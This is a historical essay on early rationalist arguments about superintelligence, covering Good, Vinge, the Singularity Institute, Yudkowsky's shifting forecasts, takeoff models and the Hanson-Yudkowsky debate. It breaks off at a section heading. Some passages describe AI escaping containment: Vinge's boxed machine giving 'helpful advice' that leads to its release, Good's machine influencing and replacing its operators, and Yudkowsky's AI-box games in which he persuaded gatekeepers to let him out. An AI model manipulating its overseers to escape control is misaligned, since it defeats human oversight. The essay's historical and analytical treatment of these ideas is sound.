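# Early rationalist writing on superintelligence and the case for putting AI risk first

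## Who wrote about superintelligence in the 2000s, and where

Between the late 1990s and the early 2010s, a small group of writers, most of them outside universities, argued that machines far more intelligent than people might arrive within decades and might destroy humanity. They wrote on mailing lists and blogs, and many came from transhumanism, a movement that favours using technology to extend human lives and abilities. Their readers gathered around two blogs, Overcoming Bias (from 2006) and LessWrong (from 2009), and outsiders now call them the rationalist community. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the most prolific of the writers, helped to found a non-profit, the Singularity Institute, at the age of twenty to work on the problem.

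These writers used "superintelligence" to mean a system far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. A chess program does not qualify, however well it plays, because it does only one thing. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) called superintelligence "the most important invention ever made" because it would do scientific research better than people can.

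### Good and Vinge

The idea was several decades old by then. I. J. Good, a mathematician who had been chief statistician in Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team, set it out in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good argued that a machine far better than any person at every intellectual activity could also design a better machine, and he thought an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

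That proviso covers most of what later writers worried about, but Good did not dwell on it there. He even wrote that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He was gloomier elsewhere. In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas about the danger, Muehlhauser (2012) quotes him in 1959 on the choice between "a Utopia" and "the extermination of the human race", and in 1970 on why people could not just switch the power off. Good reasoned that the machine could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, and later replace them with robots. In the 1970 piece he also asked for an association to study the matter and hoped for a thorough discussion of safeguards by 1980. Thirty years later, the Singularity Institute came close to the association he had in mind.

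The second source was Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and added that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He called the event the Singularity because existing models of the future would stop working. He described four routes to it: AI, computer networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain.

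Vinge also considered and rejected two obvious safeguards. The first was to isolate the machine from the world. He compared the machine to a person shut in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over years, as the prisoner experiences time, the prisoner would surely find some "helpful advice" that led to release. The second was to build strict rules into the machine. Vinge thought rules tight enough to be safe would make it less able than its unrestricted rivals, so competition would favour the dangerous versions. He expected bans to fail for the same reason, and he counted human extinction among the possible results.

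Yudkowsky later turned the first of these arguments into a game. He played an AI in a box, and another person played the gatekeeper, who decided whether to let it out. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* lists three such games between 2002 and 2005, and he talked his way out each time. Three games between people are weak evidence about what a machine could do, but they are a reason to doubt anyone who is sure they would never open the box.

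### From mailing lists to blogs

The extropians, transhumanists who hoped that technology would remove most of the limits on human life, started a mailing list in 1991. According to Muehlhauser, hundreds of its discussions contained ideas that Yudkowsky, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel later developed in public. In September 1998 the list spent two weeks discussing Vinge's idea, and Vinge took part. Fifteen of the posts remain online (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998). Hal Finney opened the discussion by asking whether humans could understand posthumans at all, and the economist Robin Hanson joined the debate.

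Yudkowsky started his own mailing list in March 1999 and posted a long "Plan to Singularity" to three lists on 1 January 2000. The first email on SL4 followed on 6 February. SL4 stands for "Shock Level Four", the top of a scale he had devised for how startling a person finds the technological future. The list carried technical argument as well as in-jokes, such as Yudkowsky's *Friendly AI Critical Failure Table* (2003), which supplied dice rolls for a role-playing game in which the players try to build a safe AI and botch it.

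On 27 July 2000, Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. The institute's stated purpose on its tax forms was to create a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". "Friendly", with a capital F, is a technical term for an AI whose benevolent goals stay stable while it rewrites and improves itself. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), Yudkowsky tried to describe the design such a system would need and to work out where its psychology would differ from a human one. The institute moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area in February 2005 and held its first public conference, the Singularity Summit, at Stanford in May 2006. It renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in January 2013.

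The academic institution closest to the movement was the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom founded at Oxford in November 2005 and directed until the university closed it in 2024. The movement adopted its vocabulary. In 2002, Bostrom had defined an existential risk as one that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. A global catastrophic risk is broader, covering any risk of serious harm to human well-being worldwide. A pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity would be a global catastrophe, but not an existential one if civilization recovered. A world dictatorship that could never fall might be existential without killing everyone. Bostrom's papers on priorities rely heavily on this distinction. In 2008, he and the astronomer Milan Ćirković edited *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which included two chapters by Yudkowsky.

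Hanson launched Overcoming Bias, a blog about errors in human judgement, in November 2006. Yudkowsky was a contributor, though summaries sometimes credit him with founding it. He had connected rationality with his work on AI since at least April 2003, when he wrote on SL4 that the institute needed bright programmers and that he planned a book on rationality to attract them. The book began as blog posts. Between 2006 and 2009 he wrote hundreds of essays, known as the Sequences, on probability, evidence, self-deception and AI. In February 2009 he set up LessWrong as a community site for the same subjects. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, many of the institute's visiting fellows first came across it through LessWrong.

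### Yudkowsky's change of mind

In the 1990s Yudkowsky wanted superintelligence as soon as possible. He reconstructed his reasoning of 1997 in Yudkowsky (2008), *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*. Either life has a meaning or it has none. If it has none, every outcome is worth the same, and nothing anyone does matters. Let *p* be the probability that life does have a meaning. The case for building a superintelligence, measured in expected value (the value of each outcome multiplied by its probability, then summed), is then:

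advantage of building = *p* × (advantage if life has meaning) + (1 − *p*) × 0

The second term vanishes, so one may act as though life has a meaning. Philosophers have failed to find out what that meaning is, so finding it is probably too hard for humans and needs a superintelligence. If the machine killed everyone, he reasoned, then either that was the right thing to do or there was no right thing to do, and neither possibility gave a reason against building it.

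The algebra correctly removes the meaningless case, but it leaves open whether the remaining advantage is positive or negative. Yudkowsky had assumed it was positive because he thought any mind clever enough to work out what is right would be bound to do it. *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, posted to the extropian list at about the same time, has the same structure and shows how far a believer could take the argument. Its writer accepts the possible death of the whole human race and holds that the relative probabilities do not really matter.

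The young Yudkowsky's second reason for haste was that weapons built with nanotechnology might arrive first and kill everyone. Neither reason was new, and much of the tradition he had inherited favoured building intelligent machines. Muehlhauser quotes Good suggesting in 1982 that people might build the machine first and then ask it to solve ethics, and the roboticist Hans Moravec arguing in 1988 that humanity needs intelligent machines to survive its other dangers.

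Yudkowsky changed his view in two steps. By 2001 he had accepted Friendly AI as a precaution, reasoning that a design known to be benevolent was a better choice than one that only might be. He was still unsure whether a superintelligence could really turn everything within its reach into paperclips. *My Naturalistic Awakening* (Yudkowsky 2008) describes what removed that doubt. In 2002 he had written a paper on how evolution produced human intelligence, and a reader, Emil Gilliam, remarked that his picture of AI looked suspiciously like his picture of a human mind. Yudkowsky dismissed the remark. Then, for a science-fiction story he never finished, he invented a physical device that forced chosen outcomes to happen without thinking. The device steered events, as human intelligence and natural selection do, and he looked for what the three had in common. He concluded that each was an optimization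 process, meaning something that steers the future into a small set of possible outcomes.

On this view, a superintelligence is a machine that predicts the likely results of possible actions and chooses actions by applying a scoring rule to those results. With a different rule, it would pursue different results just as skillfully. Nothing in the machinery itself makes it favor what humans call right. When Yudkowsky applied the idea to his own 1997 design, he concluded that it would have wiped out humanity for no purpose, converting everything in reach into general-purpose tools such as computers with no programs to run.

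This was a change of concept, and by Yudkowsky's own account no experiment or advance in AI prompted it. A reader who rejects the concept has no reason to follow him, and one commenter objected at once that plenty of minds, including the commenter's own, do not work as optimization processes in this sense. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), Yudkowsky dates the break to late 2002, when he stopped and told himself that he was not ready to write code and would not go ahead until he knew it was safe. He did not give up on building the AI. A reader replied that solving the safety problem would probably take longer than building the first powerful AI, so a group that insisted on solving it first was unlikely to win the race.

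Yudkowsky wrote these memoirs about six years after the event, and said that he could not bear to reread his old work and was unsure what year things had happened. The LessWrong wiki page by Yudkowsky and Ruby, *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age*, dates the last step to 2003, but someone who had been on the lists at the time remembered most of it happening about a year earlier than he did. The order of the two steps is more certain, because *Creating Friendly AI*, published in June 2001, already treats a harmful AI as a real possibility.

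### Who paid, and how much

In December 2002 Yudkowsky offered his ideas on enhancing human intelligence to anyone willing to spend at least $100 million a year. The institute's finances were about a thousandth of that. In its first large fundraiser, from December 2005 to February 2006, PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel led a challenge that matched donations up to $100,000. Thiel joined the institute's board of advisors that February and kept donating for years. Five years later, Edwin Evans and Skype co-creator Jaan Tallinn matched donations up to $125,000.

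Sums like these pay for a few salaries. The institute appointed a volunteer coordinator in 2002 and was still looking for an executive director in April 2003. Tyler Emerson took the job in March 2004, and Michael Anissimov became advocacy director a month later. Goertzel joined as director of research in 2007, and summer interns came in 2008. In November 2009 an intern, Amy Willey Labenz, discovered that a former contractor had stolen $118,803, more than Thiel's whole matching fund, and by the end of the year she was chief compliance officer.

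### The argument in five sentences

Spread over thousands of posts, the case these writers made comes down to this:

1. Machines more intelligent than any human could exist within decades.
2. Once AI can improve AI, the step from roughly human ability to superintelligence could be too fast for people to correct their mistakes.
3. Unless its builders solve a hard technical problem in advance, such a machine will have goals whose pursuit is disastrous for humanity.
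4. Because the loss would include every future generation as well as the present one, this danger deserves more effort than any other global risk.
5. Work done now, years ahead of the machines, can change how things turn out.

The five claims are separable, and few of the people named here would have accepted all of them as stated. Vinge was confident of the first but much less confident of the last. He thought that nobody could prevent the Singularity and that people had only some freedom to choose the conditions in which it began. Goertzel's actions fit poorly with the third. In July 2008, while he was the institute's director of research, he launched OpenCog, a project to build general AI, with the institute's support. That September, Yudkowsky published an essay on why he himself was not ready to write code.

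Hanson, the main dissenter, was part of the same community. He had argued with Yudkowsky on the extropian list in 1998 and given him a platform on Overcoming Bias. At the end of 2008 he used that blog to dispute the second claim at length, in an exchange that the institute later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

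## The claim that superhuman AI could arrive within decades

The first of the five claims has a weak form, that nobody can rule out superhuman AI in the coming decades, and a strong form, which gives a year for its arrival. The movement's writers made both, and over roughly ten years Yudkowsky moved from the strong form to something close to the weak one.

### The dates

Yudkowsky was seventeen when he told a mailing list about his new web page, "Staring into the Singularity". In the announcement, *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law* (Yudkowsky, 1996), he gave the page's practical advice as "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" On the page, he used the speed of current computers and the time it took to double to calculate that computers would match the brain's estimated processing power in 2021. AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI* describes the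 calculation as hardware extrapolation plus a simple model of computers speeding up their own improvement.

In a September 1999 post titled *Re: Singularity?*, he guessed that AI researchers would need until 2020 if he was not in charge, but he wanted it done by 2005.

Yudkowsky's announcement of 1 January 2000, *SITE: The Plan to Singularity*, gave a target date of 2010. In the plan itself, *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) called 2010 the probable deadline for beating more destructive technologies and said it was not the most likely date. He feared nanotechnology most. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, later quoted Yudkowsky's 1999 guess that nanotechnology would come "no later than 2010" (Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*).

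A year later, Yudkowsky had a real forecast, and the date was soon. Jim Fehlinger, a reader of his web articles, asked about it in *What's in store for 2008?* (2001). Fehlinger remembered the date moving from 2035 to 2025 and then to 2008. In *Re: What's in store for 2008?* (2001), Yudkowsky replied that his range still ran to 2020, but that 2025 now seemed "ridiculously far" beyond the expected date. He said this was mainly because he had worked out how to build the AI himself on a Beowulf network, a cluster of ordinary computers. He had previously written in the *Plan* that a mind was too complex for any single project with realistic funding.

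In January 2002, in *Re: When Singularity?*, he estimated that the Singularity would arrive between 2005 and 2020, with 2008 to 2015 more likely. He later explained that the narrower range was his real guess, and that he got the wider one by extending it until any date outside seemed unlikely.

Most other writers predicted later dates. Moravec had projected strong AI for about 2010, but the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted 2029 in a 2005 book. Vinge had expected it by 2030. According to AI Impacts, Bostrom called superintelligence plausible in the first third of the twenty-first century in a 1997 paper, and added in 2008 that he did not put the probability above one half.

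By 2010 Yudkowsky had stopped naming years and spoke instead of "one to ten decades", probably towards the lower end. The institute was more cautious. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) wrote that nobody knew how to build a human-level AI, so nobody could be very confident that it would arrive in the next few decades, but nobody could rule out unforeseen advances either. Given the stakes, they thought safety planning should allow for AI in the medium term. This argument does not depend on any of the dates above being right.

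### Computing power as a clock

Moravec, Kurzweil and the young Yudkowsky all used the same basic method. They estimated how much computing the brain does, then projected the growth of computing power to find the year when it would reach that estimate. The projection was appealing because computing power had risen steadily for decades.

The trouble is in the estimate. Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, later took the method apart in an imaginary argument with Moravec. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work.) He treated the date as the product of three factors, which one can write like this. Let *C*(*t*) be the computing power available in year *t*, let *K*(*t*) be what people know by then about cognition and algorithms, and let *R*(*K*) be the computing power needed to build AGI with that much knowledge.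 AGI becomes possible in the first year when

*C*(*t*) ≥ *R*(*K*(*t*))

Only *C* can be read off a graph. *K* is hard to measure, and almost nobody knows the shape of *R*. A forecaster who sets *R* equal to the brain's processing power assumes that engineers will need about as much computing power as evolution's design uses. They might need a thousand times less if they find a better design, or vastly more if they have to find a design by brute search.

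In January 2001, Yudkowsky cut his estimate of the computing power AI would require by three or four orders of magnitude. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, and he reasoned that the brain uses huge numbers of them in parallel to do quickly what a fast chip could do one step after another. Even a spreadsheet would need massively parallel hardware if it ran on 200-hertz processors. If computing power doubled every two years, this argument alone would make a forecast based only on hardware twenty years earlier for a thousandfold cut and nearly twenty-seven years earlier for a ten-thousandfold cut. Yudkowsky moved his own date earlier mainly because he believed he could build the machine himself, and the hardware argument was a secondary reason.

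Hardware trends do support the weaker claim that if computing keeps getting cheaper, any given AI design will become easier to try, and more people will be able to try it. In the 2021 essay, Yudkowsky compares this to a world in which destroying the Earth gets easier every year. People there would know they had a serious problem, but not when it would become an emergency. By 2010 the institute had stopped using hardware as its main argument. Yudkowsky and colleagues called AI "primarily a software problem" that would need new insight.

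### The brain as proof of possibility

The human brain is a physical system, and natural selection produced it without any understanding. So a physical system can have human-level intelligence, and a fairly simple process can produce one. Yudkowsky and colleagues went further and called humans "the first and possibly dumbest species" able to build a technological civilization. Evolution stopped at the first design that was good enough, so better ones probably exist.

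This is a good argument against anyone who thinks machine intelligence is impossible in principle, but it doesn't help predict when machine intelligence might arrive. People could see from birds that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before they could build an airplane.

Yudkowsky sometimes drew stronger conclusions from the brain. In his 2008 exchange with Hanson, he argued that its design must be fairly small, since a person's genome fits in under a gigabyte, and that a modest change in architecture must matter a great deal, since chimpanzees have nearly the same brain but do no science. Both observations are suggestive, but Garfinkel points out that the size of a program is different from the computing power it needs. He is willing to suppose that about ten million lines of code could be enough to train a system with a person's abilities. Computing power could still be the bottleneck,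 because even a short program can need an enormous amount of it. A baby's genome also doesn't contain what an adult knows, and a machine has to acquire that knowledge too.

### Many roads to the same place

The third supporting argument doesn't depend on any particular technology succeeding. Programmers might find new algorithms. If they failed, neuroscientists might scan a human brain in enough detail to run it as software, which is called brain emulation. If that also failed, drugs, genetic changes or implants might produce cleverer researchers who would succeed where the others had not. This kind of argument is called disjunctive because it holds if any one of the routes succeeds.

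The arithmetic is favourable. If each of three independent routes has a 20% chance of success by some date, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) ≈ 49%

The combined chance that at least one of the three routes succeeds is much better than the chance for any of them alone, but this depends on the routes being independent. If they would all fail for a common reason, such as intelligence depending on details of the brain that no one will understand for a century, then having three of them adds almost nothing, and the combined chance stays near 20%. A war or a long economic slump could also delay them all.

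The routes overlap in other ways. Brain emulation needs computing power, as do the algorithms it is meant to replace, and enhanced researchers would still have to find an algorithm or build an emulation. Yudkowsky himself had doubts about the enhancement route. In his 1996 announcement he also introduced "Algernon's Law", the claim that any simple enhancement of the human mind is a net evolutionary disadvantage, presumably because natural selection would otherwise have made the change already. In the *Plan* he judged AI easier to develop than enhanced human intelligence.

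The disjunctive argument is a good reply to someone who says AI will fail because one favourite method has failed. But to get a probability from it, one must estimate each route's chance of success and how much the routes depend on one another, which the early writers rarely did.

### Objections of the time

The organizers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave AI its name, badly underestimated how hard the problem was, and later optimists repeated the mistake. Yudkowsky and colleagues conceded this but argued that past failures do not show that AI will never succeed. They listed advantages that earlier researchers had lacked: better learning algorithms, more industry research funding, faster hardware, enormous datasets and new findings in neuroscience. Their answer is fair but limited. A poor record is a reason to widen the range of predicted dates, but it doesn't support predicting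 either that superhuman AI will never arrive or that it would arrive in 2008.

Sceptics suspected wishful thinking too. A Scientific American columnist wrote in *In the Year 9595* that his "baloney-detection alarm" went off whenever a prophet predicted that the biggest event in history would happen within his own lifetime. He wanted someone, for once, to predict it for the year 7510. Fehlinger's calculations about his age and mortgage show that the temptation was real. Still, a motive for believing something is not evidence against it, and people who expected AI in 7510 would have had little reason to write about it. *Futurist Thought and Singularity*, a personal web page, noted that people tend to move their predicted dates later over time, though if Fehlinger remembered correctly, Yudkowsky had been moving his earlier.

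The sharpest objection came from people willing to be convinced. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, challenged Yudkowsky's timescale in a recorded conversation on the video site Bloggingheads. One LessWrong contributor thought Yudkowsky had answered him with throwaway remarks. In 2010 the same contributor complained that, as far as anyone could tell, nobody at the institute had published a detailed explanation of why superhuman AI should come so soon. The contributor granted, however, that if Yudkowsky was right about the date, the institute was right to concentrate on AI.

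A defender replied that nobody could do the analysis the critic wanted, because anyone who knew exactly which obstacles remained would have nearly finished building the AI. The remaining options were disjunctive arguments and what the community called antipredictions, claims that sound bold but only deny that the future will fall in some narrow range. This reply explains why the institute could not offer a detailed schedule. It also weakens Yudkowsky's "probably on the lower side", which is a claim about the schedule.

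### How the forecasts turned out

By October 2026, enough of the predicted dates have passed to check them. The test is whether superintelligence has arrived, except in the rows that name human-level AI or nanotechnology instead.

| Forecaster | Made in | Forecast | Standing in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 1988 | About 2010 (human-level AI) | Wrong |
| Vinge | 1993 | Within thirty years; surprised if after 2030 | First part wrong, second open |
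| Yudkowsky | 1996 | 2021 | Wrong |
| Bostrom | 1997 | Plausible by about 2033 | Open |
| Yudkowsky | 1999 | Nanotechnology no later than 2010 | Wrong |
| Yudkowsky | 2002 | 2005–2020, more likely 2008–2015 | Wrong |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | 2029 (human-level AI) | Open |
| Yudkowsky | By 2010 | One to ten decades | Open until about 2110 |

The last forecast has survived partly because it is so hard to refute.

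The writers were also wrong about how progress would come. In the *Plan*, Yudkowsky wrote that a seed AI, a program able to improve itself, would take a great deal of brilliant coding and design. He dismissed the idea that it was a matter of "a few simple reductive principles and a lot of hardware", or of simple principles and a lot of knowledge. Companies now build the leading systems by training large neural networks on vast amounts of text with vast amounts of computing power, which is much closer to what he dismissed. In 2010, Yudkowsky and colleagues did list enormous datasets as one of five new advantages.

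The *Plan* was more accurate about business. It described an AI industry with many firms competing for profit, and it called source code "the natural domain of AI", with programming tools as the first big product. AI companies now make much of their money from such tools. But Yudkowsky later wrote in a note added to the *Plan* that the industry might be unnecessary, because a private research team might build a seed AI with fewer resources than he had thought. He kept the original strategy as a fallback. In the 2008 exchange he imagined AI coming from a few programmers in a basement with a handful of deep insights, but it has developed through a long series of commercial products, each somewhat better than the last.

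Garfinkel wrote his review in 2022, after Yudkowsky had published an essay suggesting that humanity was almost certain to die and could at best die with dignity. Garfinkel wanted readers to give Yudkowsky's estimates no more weight than those of other clever people who had studied the problem for a long time. Garfinkel thought two of his own examples were clear-cut. One was the nanotechnology forecast, in which human extinction was the default result. The other was the institute's belief in 2001 that its own AI would surpass humans "probably around 2008 or 2010". To build that AI, the institute was developing a programming language called Flare, which nobody now uses. Garfinkel's other examples were more debatable, including Yudkowsky's confidence in 2008 that AI would need little computing power. Hanson had put more weight on computing power and accumulated content, which Garfinkel thought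 looked better in hindsight. But he noted that Hanson had also praised Cyc, a project to type in common-sense knowledge by hand, which now looks like a dead end.

Garfinkel admitted that he had cherry-picked the examples, and many of the replies attacked him for it. Some readers objected that Yudkowsky had been about twenty at the time, that he had publicly disowned everything he wrote before 2003, and that the 2001 forecast came with the words "only a guess". Others disputed the verdict on 2008, arguing that deep learning had vindicated Yudkowsky over Hanson because one simple and general architecture, which fits in a few dozen lines of code, had replaced whole families of specialized programs. Both sides can cite the same systems as evidence, since the code is short, as Yudkowsky expected, but running it takes an enormous amount of computing power, which he did not expect.

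Another reply came from an alignment researcher, who argued that Yudkowsky had found important ideas before almost anyone else, and that people who open up a new subject always have a mixed record, while cautious people avoid one by predicting nothing. Garfinkel agreed that Yudkowsky was original but denied that this made his probabilities reliable. Garfinkel's argument was stronger, because someone can be the first to notice a danger and still be a bad judge of when it will arrive, and a forecast still counts as part of a person's record after they disown it. Garfinkel later wrote that he should have said more about how he chose the examples, and that he should have either defended his advice about deference properly or left it out.

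His claim that Yudkowsky had never acknowledged his failed predictions was weaker. The 2021 essay mentions "a certain teenaged futurist" who in 1999 predicted AI in 2020 and a nanotechnology war before 2015. Yudkowsky presents him as plainly wrong, and adds in his defence that almost nobody in 1999 was giving probability distributions for such things.

### Timelines in late 2026

Forecasters now have a curve of what AI systems can do, which the early writers lacked. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, gives them a set of tasks, mostly in software, and measures how long skilled people need for the same work. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured in human time, that it completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. A correction in March cut the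 recent values by up to a fifth. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer.

METR's January figures imply that the horizon has doubled every 89 days since 2024. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic, which makes Claude, gave a doubling time of about four months and said that if the trend holds, AI could in 2027 do tasks that take a person weeks. The horizon is a better measure than Moravec's because it tracks performance directly and needs no guess about the brain. One weakness, which it shares with his, is that nobody knows what horizon would amount to superhuman AI, or how well success on tidy tasks that a program can score carries over to work where people disagree about what counts as success.

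Forecasts vary widely. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI set a target of having an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In July 2026, the forecast listed on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, for the first general AI system was October 2032. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reported much later medians of 2050 for its experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with an exceptional record on other questions. Both medians assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely.

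Some of the gap comes from definitions. The institute asked about AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, a much higher bar than OpenAI's research assistant. Some of it is real disagreement. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks language models will not lead to human-level intelligence, as Alliancy reported in *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (September 2026). Even the slow forecasters' median is only about 25 years away. In 2001 Yudkowsky would have thought 2050 absurdly late, but it is well within his later range of "one to ten decades".

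## The claim that AI would improve itself rapidly

The early writers used "takeoff" to mean the transition from the first AI that matches human researchers to a far better one. Knowing when it would start would not settle how long it would take. A soft takeoff lasts years or decades, long enough for people to notice mistakes and correct them, while a hard takeoff lasts days to months. Yudkowsky expected a hard takeoff.

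AI research is intellectual work, so a good enough AI can do it. It improves its own design or designs a successor. The resulting system is better at research, so it finds the next improvement sooner, or finds one that the first system would have missed, and the loop repeats. This is usually called recursive self-improvement, and Good's "intelligence explosion" is the case in which the loop keeps getting faster.

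*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) revisits a toy model of this process that the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. In the model, the AI researchers run on the computers they are improving. If the first doubling of computer speed takes them two years, the second takes one year, because they now think twice as fast, and the third takes six months. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into four years.

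The model assumes that every doubling needs the same amount of thinking. If each one needs twice as much as the last, the extra speed only offsets the extra thinking, and every doubling takes two years. If each needs three times as much, the doublings take two years, then three, then four and a half, and there is no explosion. Most of the dispute since then has been about which case is closest to the truth.

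In a July 2026 note for METR, two economists found that some people use "recursive self-improvement" for any feedback from AI to AI research, while others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for AI research done without people. An announcement that recursive self-improvement has begun could therefore mean only that AI is contributing something to AI research.

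### The chain-reaction comparison

In *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, Yudkowsky (2008) expected much stronger feedback from AI than from earlier kinds of progress, because an AI could rewrite the system that does the improving. Evolution improved organisms enormously, but mutation and selection kept working in much the same way. People have accumulated knowledge with brains that are about the same as they were ten thousand years ago.

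He compared self-improving AI to the first nuclear reactor. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine". Nine years later Enrico Fermi's group was stacking layers of graphite and uranium in a squash court in Chicago. The reaction depended on *k*, the average number of further fissions that one fission causes. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. Fermi calculated that *k* would reach 1 between the 56th and 57th layers. On 2 December 1942 his team pulled out the last control rod in stages. The radiation rose and levelled off several times, then kept rising after they pulled the rod out another twelve inches.

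Yudkowsky replaced fissions with improvements, so *k* became the number of further improvements that one improvement sets off. He compared *k* = 0.9994, where one improvement leads to about 1,667 in total, or 1/(1 − *k*), before the process stops, with *k* = 1.0006, where it never stops. Builders who added to the system at a steady pace might see little difference between the two until *k* passed 1.

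The comparison with Fermi's reactor shows that steady work can have a sudden result, but it is much weaker evidence that AI has such a threshold near human level. Fermi could calculate *k* in advance, and nobody knew how to do that for AI. Growth can also be slow after the threshold is crossed. At *k* = 1.0006, the reaction takes about 1,155 generations to double. That is quick if each generation lasts a fraction of a second, but it is more than a thousand years if each lasts a year. Improvements to an AI may also get harder to find as the easy ones run out, and *k* could then fall back below 1.

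Yudkowsky had other reasons for expecting a jump. One was the gap in intelligence between people and chimpanzees, even though the human brain is only about three times as large and its prefrontal cortex about six times as large. The pressure of natural selection did not suddenly increase when humans appeared, so he thought AI might jump in the same way even if people did all the improving. A promising prototype might also attract $100 million in funding and run on a thousand times as much computing power. He doubted that this would produce anything like a thousand times the intelligence, but he had no way to calculate how much it would produce.

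He also thought people would misjudge how close AI was to surpassing them. In a draft of the chapter, Yudkowsky (2006) wrote that the whole range from village idiot to Einstein fits into a small dot on the range from amoeba to human. An AI moving along that scale could look stupid until shortly before it overtook everyone. In 2010 Yudkowsky and colleagues added that if software is the hard part, by the time someone solves it there might be enough surplus hardware to run many copies of the AI at high speed. They also noted that diminishing returns could slow improvement and that its rate was hard to estimate.

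Yudkowsky wrote that he assumed large jumps partly because that was the conservative assumption for anyone planning for safety. This is a good reason to prepare for a hard takeoff, but it does not make one more likely.

### The Hanson-Yudkowsky debate

Hanson and Yudkowsky's exchange on Overcoming Bias began in November 2008 and ran to dozens of posts. They used "foom" to mean an AI improving itself very quickly. Carl Shulman and James Miller contributed guest posts.

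Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, whose tools are good at improving one another. It keeps its main improvements secret until its costs are low enough for it to dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that this had even a tiny chance of working. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones come from a large community of builders and users.

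Hanson also thought change could be fast. He saw economic history as long periods of steady growth separated by short transitions to a much faster rate. By his rough figures, the world economy doubled about every 250,000 years among foragers, every thousand years under farming, and every fifteen years under industry. Another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to weeks or months, and he thought machine intelligence could cause it, most likely through brain emulation. But he expected much of the world economy to speed up together. When life began, one form eliminated every other. The winners in the transitions to farming and industry gained a much smaller lead, and Hanson thought this was mainly because information leaks. Competitors copy what works, and more easily when they share standards.

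Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed more about where the gains would occur than about how fast they would come. Yudkowsky expected one project to pull away from everyone else, while Hanson expected gains to spread from firm to firm. Hanson listed fifteen factors that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead. Yudkowsky accepted all of them and added several, including "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own work. He thought this explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not, since Engelbart's tools left their users' brains unchanged. He also expected less sharing, because AI projects with different values might keep a great deal from each other, whereas Engelbart had little reason to keep the mouse from fellow scientists.

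Yudkowsky's main evidence was evolution. Fairly steady selection had produced the human brain, and that brain had transformed the planet in a few thousand years without changing much. In both cases, the results did little to improve the process that produced them. When results do improve that process, as when an AI improves itself, he argued that growth should either die out or accelerate sharply. Moderate growth would require returns that diminished at just the right rate, which he thought unlikely. He also emphasized insight, meaning a single idea that makes a whole class of problems easier. A few such ideas about intelligence could put one small team far ahead.

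Hanson objected to the method, arguing that abstractions such as recursivity are easy to invent and that people should test them on familiar cases before applying them to something nobody has seen. Economists had tested their ideas about growth and innovation on many industries. Yudkowsky replied that history contains so few transitions of this size that many different curves fit them, so a forecaster has to reason about causes.

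Hanson conceded that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century, that its impact would be almost without precedent, and that some people should be working on how to make it friendly. He put the chance of one hand-coded AI going suddenly from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1%, and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%. Yudkowsky conceded that his forecast was only qualitative and gave no growth rate. He also said he would be very sceptical of an UberTool Corporation that talked about return on investment, because people who believed in such a plan would not act that way. They debated again in person in 2011 without settling the disagreement.

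Hanson has so far been closer to right on the narrower question. Several companies sell leading AI systems of similar ability, and ideas pass between them through papers, products and staff. This is weak evidence against Yudkowsky's central claim, because people still direct the research at all of these companies.

### Chalmers's premises

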